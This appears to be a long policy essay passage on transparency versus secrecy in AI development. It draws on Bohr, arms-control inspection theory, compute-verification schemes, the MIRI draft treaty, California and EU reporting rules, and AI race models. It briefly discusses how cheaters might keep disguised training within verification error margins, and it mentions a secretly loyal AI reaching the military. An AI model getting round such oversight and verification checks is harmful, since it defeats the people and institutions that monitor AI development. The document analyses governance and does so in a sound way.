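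- The company would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes the system does not endanger the public, and would keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking for approval.

The measures support one another, since researchers with access to a model can check the claims in its safety case, and employees can point out what the safety case omits. However, a developer could delay the reporting duty by delaying the benchmark test. Kokotajlo also concedes that the same small group would still make the final decisions, though more people would take part in the debate. He is less confident in these proposals than in his account of the danger.

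### Bohr's open world

The argument for openness between rival states is much older. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had worked with the wartime atomic bomb project, began sending memoranda to American leaders in 1944 and published parts of them in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He had told President Roosevelt that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb.

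Bohr expected atomic weapons to become easier to produce, so that any large industrial country could eventually build them. Fear of falling behind had already driven several countries to begin secret research. He thought states could prevent a race only by sharing scientific information and opening their factories and military preparations to inspection, which they would do only in return for a guarantee of common security. He wanted the leading country to offer openness early, because a rival that had already begun its own programme might see a later offer as an attempt at coercion. By 1948 he was urging the United States to offer full mutual openness even if the Soviet Union seemed likely to refuse, because a refusal would suggest that the Soviets had little confidence in their own cause.

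In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal for openness, and an arms race followed. The arms race doesn't prove Bohr right, because Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the bomb project, might have refused to open his own country.

The Soviet Union did become more open four decades later. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) reports that the letter first appeared in Russian in October 1985. Between 1986 and 1989, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov started several initiatives that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. Frank von Hippel, in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), credits them with helping to end the nuclear arms race. But Velikhov was advising Mikhail Gorbachev, who already wanted arms control, so the openness may have been partly a result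 of improving relations.

Bohr's early memoranda are compatible with governments sharing information only with each other. He made his case to governments in private, and first proposed consultation between allies. Two rivals that showed each other everything would have less reason to fear a hidden project, even if they showed the public nothing. By 1950 he wanted the public informed too, arguing that citizens could work together for the common good only if they knew the general conditions in their country. He refused to join a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons that year because he thought any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information, according to NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*.

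Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, recalled in an essay quoted by the newsletter johnw that Niels Bohr wanted openness about anything that might threaten the world's security, but privacy for individuals. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo similarly says that AI companies should publish their research but keep customers' conversations private.

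Bohr thought inspection would work because making bomb material takes unusual industrial plants. The partial equivalent for AI is large data centres, which countries could declare and which hold about 99 per cent of the computing that matters, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview. The equivalent is only partial because a researcher can memorise a better training method and take it anywhere.

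### The security objection

Frontier AI research is already vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Critics of openness see no reason to make a rival's work easier. A reader of the AI Futures Project essay warns that published results would show competitors which research to pursue and help them raise money. Competitors could also use a model's answers to train cheaper imitations.

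Kokotajlo replies that China will very likely learn what American systems can do anyway, even without the weights and code, and that a safety case would tell it little that could speed up its own research. He adds that company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the harm disclosure would do.

Kokotajlo's reply applies better to China than to other American companies, which probably spy less effectively. It also depends on poor security, which he expects companies to improve. The better they protect their secrets, the more a rival would learn from what they publish.

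Terrorists or criminals might also misuse the access that Kokotajlo would give to researchers. Readers of his essay discussed limiting how much each researcher could use a model and having people check about one in a thousand conversations. The reader who had raised the problem agreed that good monitoring was possible. The readers did not settle whether American companies would spend less on safety if the race between them were closer.

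In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Under its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would publish almost all their research, including code and algorithms, which goes much further than Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal. They would keep the weights and some of the training data inside guarded data centres, where a limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would slow any theft. At that rate, copying ten terabytes of weights would take almost four months, even if the thief had sole use of the connection.

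The plan compares this with tighter arrangements. The figures are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts.

| Arrangement | What the public could examine | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish almost all research | Nearly everything except the weights and some data | About 67 per cent |
| Researchers and auditors work inside a security boundary but can go home | Reports, with sensitive parts removed | About 47 per cent |
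| Researchers and auditors cannot leave or send information out | Almost nothing about the research | About 14 per cent |

If the guesses are roughly right, the middle arrangement would prevent less than a third of the leakage while hiding much of the evidence from the public. Researchers would still carry ideas out in their heads. Leaks are acceptable under the plan because the United States and China would also limit the pace of research and inspect each other's data centres. No such limits exist today, so the plan doesn't show that a company should publish its algorithms on its own.

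Publishing research could also make risky work less attractive. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but each company has a reason to explore alternatives in case a competitor does so first. If competitors could copy any discovery at once, making it first would bring little advantage.

An acknowledged risk of the plan is that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them. *Additional research for Plan A* also expresses great uncertainty about covert projects, which could use whatever leaked. It puts the chance of the plan, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20 per cent. The METR researcher would welcome such openness but expects governments to settle for outside audits.

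Openness can reveal a dispute without settling it. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job, and companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice. Governments then disagree about whether to allow it. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040*, says the plan has no procedures for resolving such conflicts.

### How long the secrecy has to last

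Some steps in the argument against secrecy apply after only a short delay, while others apply only when people keep a secret for months or years. Many of these steps also apply to a closed arrangement.

| Step | How long the secrecy must last | Does it apply to a closed arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| A few people misjudge the system's safety | Until the company gives it important work | Yes, if outsiders cannot examine the system |
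| The president protects the project from whistleblowers | As long as anyone else could stop it | Partly, since he could still punish staff who reveal safety problems |
| Leaders avoid a shutdown | Until it is too late to stop them | Much less, because legislators know whom to question |
| A secretly loyal AI reaches the army | Perhaps years, across several generations of models | Yes, if the training records stay hidden |
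| One group gains an unbeatable lead | Until rivals can no longer catch up | Yes, because knowing about a lead does not close it |

A short delay in disclosure becomes more dangerous as research speeds up. If AI made research ten times faster, a company that waited one month before telling outsiders would hide ten months of progress at the old pace, and a six-month delay would hide five years. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubts that AI would advance in such a sudden jump, and expects a lot of competition. If that is right, outsiders could guess the leading company's capabilities from its competitors' products, and the steps that need long secrecy would become less likely.

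Supporters of a closed project could try to answer the safety argument by putting independent judges inside it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. The team might notice errors that the managers had missed, but nobody outside the project would know if its leaders ignored the team's warnings.

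## The case for public rules with protected details

Supporters of layered arrangements would also rely on independent judges, but would place them outside the project and publish the rules they enforce. The public could then debate whether a limit was sensible, and a company could work out whether the limit applied to it, while the weights and training methods stayed hidden from rivals.

Arms control offers a precedent for public rules with protected details. Anyone can read the START I treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, but the two governments shared the locations of their weapons under a classified side agreement. Such an arrangement could be harder to build for AI, because the transparency needed to verify compliance can also expose information that compromises security.

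### When no inspection is both informative and safe

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to admit inspectors because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see things that would help an enemy. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because admitting inspectors could remove that fear.

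Coe and Vaynman model a deal between a state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. The deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it is not worthwhile. Under the security requirement, they must learn so little else that the watching state would rather keep the deal than attack or build up its forces.

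Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2 points a year and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 100, so the cheater expects to gain 8. It loses the benefits of the deal, worth 20 points, if the weapon succeeds and everyone sees it, or if inspectors find the programme first. If *p* is the chance that inspectors find a programme that has not yet succeeded, cheating does not pay when

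(0.1 + 0.9*p*) × 20 ≥ 8

The inspectors therefore need at least a one in three chance of finding the programme.

Now suppose the deal is worth at most 50 points to the inspecting state, and attacking would be worth 40 without inspectors in the country. If each 5 percentage points of detection add 1 point to the value of attacking, inspection is safe until the chance of detection reaches 50 per cent, and any level between 33 and 50 per cent will support a deal. But if inspectors pick up more military secrets, so that each 2 percentage points add 1 point, inspection stops being safe at 20 per cent. That is below the 33 per cent needed for inspection to be informative, so no level will support a deal.

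The model also implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the state would have no reason to refuse thorough inspection, so a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. For AI, this suggests that reducing what inspectors learn may matter more than persuading rivals to trust each other.

The trade-off is worse when a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did without inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. AI is a much harder case because a forbidden training run uses the same chips as ordinary commercial work, in a building that also holds the weights, the code and customers' data.

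Iraq shows how a state can obstruct inspectors even when it has no weapons to hide. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed them also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had reason to search both. But those searches could also have shown the United States, which was helping his opponents, how to get past his security. Iraq obstructed them more than any other inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons.

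The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. AI companies that cite security when they refuse inspectors could have similar motives.

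These cases show that officials worried about the trade-off, but they do not show how often it decided the outcome. Gorbachev already wanted arms control, and a leader who wants a treaty may judge its risks more leniently.

A neutral inspector could in theory see everything and report only whether a state had complied, but states may fear that the inspector is biased or that a rival has infiltrated its staff, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Better technology does not necessarily help, because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, new tools such as small satellites and AI can make both inspection more informative and espionage more effective.

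### Ways to check AI work without exposing it

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove: that its account of how it trained and used its models is true, that its test results come from the right models, that its known data centres have done no other large-scale AI work, and that it has no hidden ones. A government that cheats will fake whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the scheme is only as strong as its weakest check. Finding hidden data centres is largely a job for intelligence agencies, and the methods below mostly concern the known ones.

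Many proposals rely on accounting for computing power. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check that the chips had no time left for a forbidden training run. Power meters can show roughly how hard the chips worked. Devices on the cables between chips can record the data passing through and check it against the register.

Some checks restrict what chips can do, so inspectors need to see less. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could answer questions efficiently but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but would not need to see the code.

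Security features built into a chip could reveal much more. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved software, and could then keep a trustworthy log of its work. With confidential computing, a sealed part of the chip runs a program that both sides have approved, and neither side can see the other's data. A government could use this to test a rival's model without receiving its weights, and to check that the tested model was the one in use. Nvidia already sells chips with confidential computing, but these may not withstand attack by a well-funded state.

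An alternative is to put a separate secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether they get the same result.

Inspectors can interview staff as well, and governments can encourage whistleblowers. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so inspectors could question a large share of them. But an engineer who explains what she worked on may reveal how it works. The draft would let her government oversee the interview, which might protect the government's secrets but would do little to encourage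 her to report its violations.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips there are, and where | Inspectors must enter the data centre | Could start at once |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train a model together | New training methods may need less data exchange | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
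| Security features in chips | Which programs ran | Neither side may trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing | Basic versions exist, but strong ones may take two to five years |
| Secure processors beside chips | Whether the work matches the register | Someone must install and guard them | One design could be ready to fit within two years |
| Repeating sampled work | Whether the results match | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Not yet built |
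| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff are willing to tell | Loyal staff may lie | Available now |

### How an inspector could check a computing limit

Suppose a public rule forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the limit in the MIRI draft. A company has 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one data centre, which gives it 30,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. It declares that it used 6,000 chip-days for a training run and 22,000 for answering customers, and that the other 2,000 were idle.

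An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even at full speed it would need more than 11,500 chip-days to reach the limit. If the register is accurate, the run was legal. To break the limit, the company must have disguised at least 5,500 chip-days of training as something else. The inspection could work like this:

1. Before the month begins, inspectors count the chips and install cameras and power meters, so that the company cannot add chips or secretly use idle ones.
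2. The company divides its work into short pieces that each use the same amount of chip time. It keeps the code, data and results on its own encrypted drives, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece, so that it cannot change its records later.
3. At the end of the month, the inspectors choose 20 pieces of the declared customer work at random.
4. The company sends the records for those pieces, still encrypted, to a small data centre that both sides have examined and guard together. A program that both sides have approved checks the fingerprints and repeats the work.
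5. For each piece, the program tells the inspectors only whether the results matched. It then deletes the records.

If the power meters confirm the idle time, any hidden training must be among the customer work and make up at least a quarter of it. The chance that 20 randomly chosen pieces of that work would all miss it is at most 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent.

The inspectors would also need to check two things about the declared training run. It must have started from random numbers, because otherwise the company could have begun with a model already trained up to the limit elsewhere. The inspectors also need to know which number format the company used, since an H100 works about twice as fast with less precise numbers. At that speed, even the declared 6,000 chip-days could slightly exceed the limit. The program can check both points inside the trusted data centre and report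 only whether the run passed.

The inspectors would learn how many chips the company had, how much electricity the chips used and how the company divided the chips' time. A competitor might want this information, but could not use it to copy the model.

The calculation assumes that disguised training always fails the check. But chips may give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, so the program has to allow for small differences, and a cheater could try to keep any discrepancies within that margin. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

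### What is ready, and what the reports assume

The main reports on verification are optimistic about the next few years, but for different reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which MIRI researchers wrote in 2024, concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon. Most of the technical methods it describes need years of research, but inspectors could make up for this with more physical access to data centres. The report assumes that governments badly want an agreement. Otherwise they would probably refuse that much access, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

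In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification harder: developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing a given ability requires, and armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that treaties may have to cover. On these assumptions, they judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. This would require special hardware in data centres and a shared data centre like the one in the example above. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

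Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think each of their six methods could eventually verify compliance on its own. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware-based methods. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review, but they tested its findings in interviews with 18 experts.

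Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage on both the Oxford and RAND reports, so agreement among the three reports is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

The reports also differ on how large a data centre must be to need inspection. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of chips, which would exempt most businesses and universities. If Harack and colleagues are right about scattered training, inspectors would have to enter far more buildings and would come across far more unrelated secrets. The MIRI draft goes further and covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

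### Confidential reports in MIRI's draft treaty

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see much more than in the example. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a government would have to send an international technical body a report that included all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would examine the material under supervision and could not take away data or storage devices.

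The draft treaty places an Executive Council above the technical body, with the United States and China as its first members. Reports to the council on whether researchers are obeying the treaty must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Inspectors who visit a suspicious site may tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty. The council can invite other countries to closed sessions and share sensitive information with them.

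Another clause weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. This lets each government reach its own conclusions, but confidentiality then protects American secrets far less well from China than from the public and other countries, and Chinese secrets far less well from the United States.

MIRI's supporters could reply that stolen training methods would be less useful to a country that had promised not to use them, but this is true only while the treaty lasts. If it collapsed, both countries would resume the race with whatever they had learned. The draft does allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive sites, which brings it closer to the other proposals.

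The draft's emergency inspections have a different weakness. A country must open a suspicious site within 24 hours of the council approving an inspection, but the council decides by consensus. As long as the United States and China are its only members, either can block an inspection of its own territory. The other could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, but American officials drew that conclusion about Iraq and were wrong.

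### Reporting to regulators in California and the EU

A government inspecting a company on its own territory has an easier task than a state inspecting a rival. The company may worry about leaks to competitors, but it does not expect the regulator to attack it, and it cannot opt out of the law as a state can decline to sign a treaty.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, but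 the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report when they put a model on the market. The report includes test results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can partly judge the results for themselves. Companies publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

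| | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on each model, and reports of serious incidents |
| When the main report is due | Regularly, even if the model is never released | When the company puts the model on the EU market |
| Can the regulator check the report? | The law gives it no power to inspect the model | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model itself |
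| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California receives reports about a model while it is still inside the company, but it has to rely on the company's own account of the risks. The EU can check much more, but its main report may arrive after staff have used the model internally for months. Companies must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations in training, but the EU's AI Act is less clear about models that never leave the company. A regulator that received California's regular reports and had the EU's power to check them would come much closer to what supporters of layered arrangements want.

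### Why should the public trust the inspectors?

When only inspectors see the evidence, the public has to trust them instead of the company. An inspector may be incompetent, hope for a job at the company, or have orders to overlook a violation. If the public learns only that a training run passed, it cannot tell a careful inspection from a careless one. Harack and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in an appendix on "who watches the watchers?"

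One answer is to appoint inspectors from rival countries, who each want to catch the other side's violations. A Chinese inspector has little reason to protect an American company, so a report signed by inspectors from both countries is more convincing than one from either alone. But this does not help if both governments want to hide the same thing, such as an embarrassing accident. An inspector from a third country would make collusion harder, but would also add another person who could leak secrets.

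Governments could also publish the design of the checks while keeping the data secret. In the example above, anyone could read the program that compares the results, and independent engineers could look for flaws in it. But they could not tell from the code whether the trusted data centre was running that program, or whether its hardware worked as claimed. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning chips to confirm that they match a published design, but they list this among the unsolved problems.

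Published statistics would give the public another way to judge inspectors. A regulator could report how many inspections it carried out, how many companies refused access and how many violations it found, without revealing how any model works. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on serious AI incidents, with combined figures and no company names. This protects companies, but it also prevents readers from seeing if one company is responsible for most of the incidents.

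Inspectors could also gain too much power. The MIRI draft would allow devices that let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Whoever controlled those devices could shut down a competitor or a critic. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to the largest AI projects and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

These safeguards work best when a rule depends on something inspectors can measure, such as the number of operations in a training run. Whether a model is safe is a matter of judgement, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of testing models as in its early stages. Kokotajlo's worry about small circles therefore applies to confidential safety reviews too. A layered arrangement could adopt the public safety cases he proposes while keeping the weights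 and data secret.

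## Does hiding progress from rivals make a race safer?

A published safety case would show rivals roughly what a developer's model can do, and therefore how close the race is. Kokotajlo expects this to make little difference to how hard they race, but in several mathematical models, knowing a rival's progress sometimes lowers and sometimes raises the risk a developer takes.

### A race that the best performer always wins

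In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

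A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1, the weaker one loses nothing by dropping all its precautions. If both teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the leader can set its safety level just below 0.6 and still win, which leaves a risk of disaster of about 40 per cent. If they know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, the leader has to keep its safety level below 0.05 to win, and the risk is about 95 per cent.

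Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A leader with capability 0.9 therefore chooses 0.45, whether its rival is at 0.3 or 0.85. If it learned that the rival was at 0.3, it could raise its safety level to 0.6, but if it learned that the rival was at 0.85, it would cut its safety level to 0.05.

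In this example, the good and bad effects of knowing a rival's capability cancel out on average. They no longer cancel if capability varies more relative to what a team can gain by cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, a leader at 1.8 that cannot see its rival chooses a safety level of 0.9. Learning that the rival is far behind can raise this only to 1, while learning that the rival is close behind can lower it almost to 0, so the leader takes less risk on average when it doesn't know.

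Lower enmity makes public knowledge less dangerous, because a weaker team then has a reason to let a careful leader win. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3. Trying to win would then be worth less than 0.3, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

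Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that do not know even their own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

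Complete ignorance is the safest case because no team finds out that it is weak and needs to gamble. Secrecy between rivals cannot create that ignorance, since a company that tests its own models still knows roughly how good they are. The realistic choice is between the cases in the last two columns, and neither is always safer.

Researchers often repeat the finding without this qualification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, states that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, and describes this result as foundational. But in the fourth row of the table, such knowledge reduces the risk by 14 percentage points.

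Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters because lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. When capabilities range up to 2, bitter rivals who keep their progress secret face a 33 per cent risk. Openness is slightly riskier than secrecy for that capability range at any given level of enmity, but if it halved the rivals' enmity, the risk would fall to 23 per cent.

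### When luck affects who wins

In Armstrong's race, even the smallest lead in performance guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) models a race that the weaker performer sometimes wins. The competitors are states building a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI or a new biological weapon.

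Decisiveness, *m*, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

A team with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. In Armstrong's race, *m* is infinite.

Luck makes the closest races much less dangerous. In Armstrong's race, two equal teams with full knowledge and an enmity of 1 would abandon all precautions. In the version with luck, each would choose a safety level of 2 divided by *m*, or complete safety if *m* is 2 or less. When *m* is 6, each chooses one-third. Cutting safety by a further 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points, but a victory at that safety level is worth only a third of a point, so the expected gain is about 0.005. The cut would also add 0.01 to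 the risk of disaster in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by the same 0.005.

The results for the three kinds of knowledge are:

- When states do not know even their own capability, the race is always at least as safe as when each knows only its own.
- When each state knows only its own capability, weak states take the most risk. Greater decisiveness always makes this race more dangerous, unless there was no risk to begin with.
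- When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, and states that are close cut corners. This race is safer than the private one at low decisiveness and can be more dangerous at high decisiveness.

In one simulation, with capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and private knowledge is safer above it. Other assumptions would move this crossover. High decisiveness does not guarantee a large benefit from secrecy. With the same capabilities and enmity but no luck, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is public or private.

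As luck plays a larger role, the danger falls faster in the public race than in the private one. In the public race, the leader knows the size of its lead and gives up most of it to be safer, so the two states end up with nearly equal performance. Added luck reduces the reward for cutting corners most when performance is this close. In the private race, the winner usually finishes further ahead, so a little luck barely changes its chances and gives both states less reason to become more careful.

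Whether to hide progress in AI therefore depends partly on decisiveness, which nobody can measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for a method that works. Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American officials could forecast how long the remaining work would take.

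The AI race depends partly on resources and partly on luck. If developers get ahead mainly by using more chips with known methods, a company with a lead will probably keep it, but if the next advance depends on an undiscovered idea, a weaker company may find it first. States act on what they believe about the race, so exaggerated claims that victory is near could lead them to cut corners on safety even if luck will largely decide the race.

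### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases. The last column gives their judgement of the risk taken by states that were, or might have been, behind.

| Case | What rivals knew | Gap with the leader | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The space race after Sputnik | The Soviet success was public | Small | High |
| Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s | Soviet capabilities were secret | Large, according to American estimates | High |
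| South Africa's nuclear weapons programme | Its progress was secret | Small | Low |
| The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most nuclear powers' arsenals were public | Large | Low |

The missile race is the best example for the view that secrecy can make a race more dangerous. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the race. He offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building its own. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it discovered that the Soviet Union had four.

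Truthful disclosure might have prevented the early panic, but it is less clear that it would have prevented the arms race. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning how far ahead it was. The model is also meant to explain the choice to neglect safety, which is different from the choice to build many missiles.

South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme from 1971, and no rival joined a race. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Secrecy may have prevented a race, but it also kept other countries from seeing how far the programme had got in time to stop it. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may hold back even if they could catch up with a rival, because they receive help with civilian nuclear technology and risk punishment if they build weapons.

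These four cases show that the model's predictions are plausible, but not how often they are right. A fair test would need a larger set of races, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The American atomic bomb programme supports the same conclusion as the missile race. Fear of a German bomb drove the programme, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for it had he known Germany would fail to build one.

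### Harm caused by the losers

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, a company that finishes second may still have a dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting the loser's precautions affect the risk too.

A shared risk of disaster gives each developer a reason to rely on the other's precautions. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two developers $400 million, and each can spend $10 million on safety to reduce the probability of that disaster by 2 percentage points. One developer's spending would save each of them $8 million on average, so a developer that counts only its own losses would not spend the money. If both spent it, each would save $16 million on average for its $10 million.

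Economists call this free-riding, and Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a "public-good effect". It is a form of moral hazard, but unlike the kind that comes from expecting a government rescue, it can arise without a government.

Free-riding can greatly reduce safety in the model. If states do not know their capabilities and enmity is 0.9, each state chooses a safety level up to 45 per cent lower when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's than when only the winner's matter. Losers also tend to be weaker states that have cut more corners, so giving their precautions more weight raises the risk further. Risk also rises with this weight in simulations where capabilities are public.

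Hiding capabilities does not help prevent free-riding. The two developers in the example could agree that each would spend $10 million as long as the other did, but each would need to see the other's spending. In both models, teams may know each other's capabilities but cannot respond to what the others spend on safety. The models therefore offer little evidence about an arrangement in which rivals could check each other's precautions while hiding how capable their systems are.

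### Bluffing and spying

When capabilities are public in these models, every team has the same accurate information, but real rivals have reasons to lie. In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85 and an enmity of 1. If the weaker team convinces the leader that its capability is only 0.3, the leader believes it has a large lead and raises its safety level to 0.59, which reduces its performance to 0.31. The weaker team can then win with a safety level of 0.53.

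In the model, this lie makes the race safer, with a 47 per cent risk of disaster compared with about 95 per cent if both teams knew the truth. But it works only while the leader believes it. A leader that has been fooled once will ignore modest claims, just as the United States could not safely ignore Khrushchev's boasts. Publishing a company's announcement does not produce the model's public case unless outsiders can check it.

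Spying creates a different problem because one side may know much more than the other. If neither of these two teams knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45 and wins. If a spy told the weaker team the leader's capability and plans, that team could win by cutting its own safety from 0.425 to just under 0.4, which would raise the risk from 55 to about 60 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying voluntary disclosure and spying as extensions of their model. Spies probably brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. A government that tries to hide its AI progress from a rival with good spies may only create one-sided knowledge, a case neither model analyses.

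### When rivals can respond to each other

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Armstrong's model cannot represent such an offer because each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. Emery-Xu's model has the same limitation, and Emery-Xu and coauthors note that information might play a different role if states could make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour.

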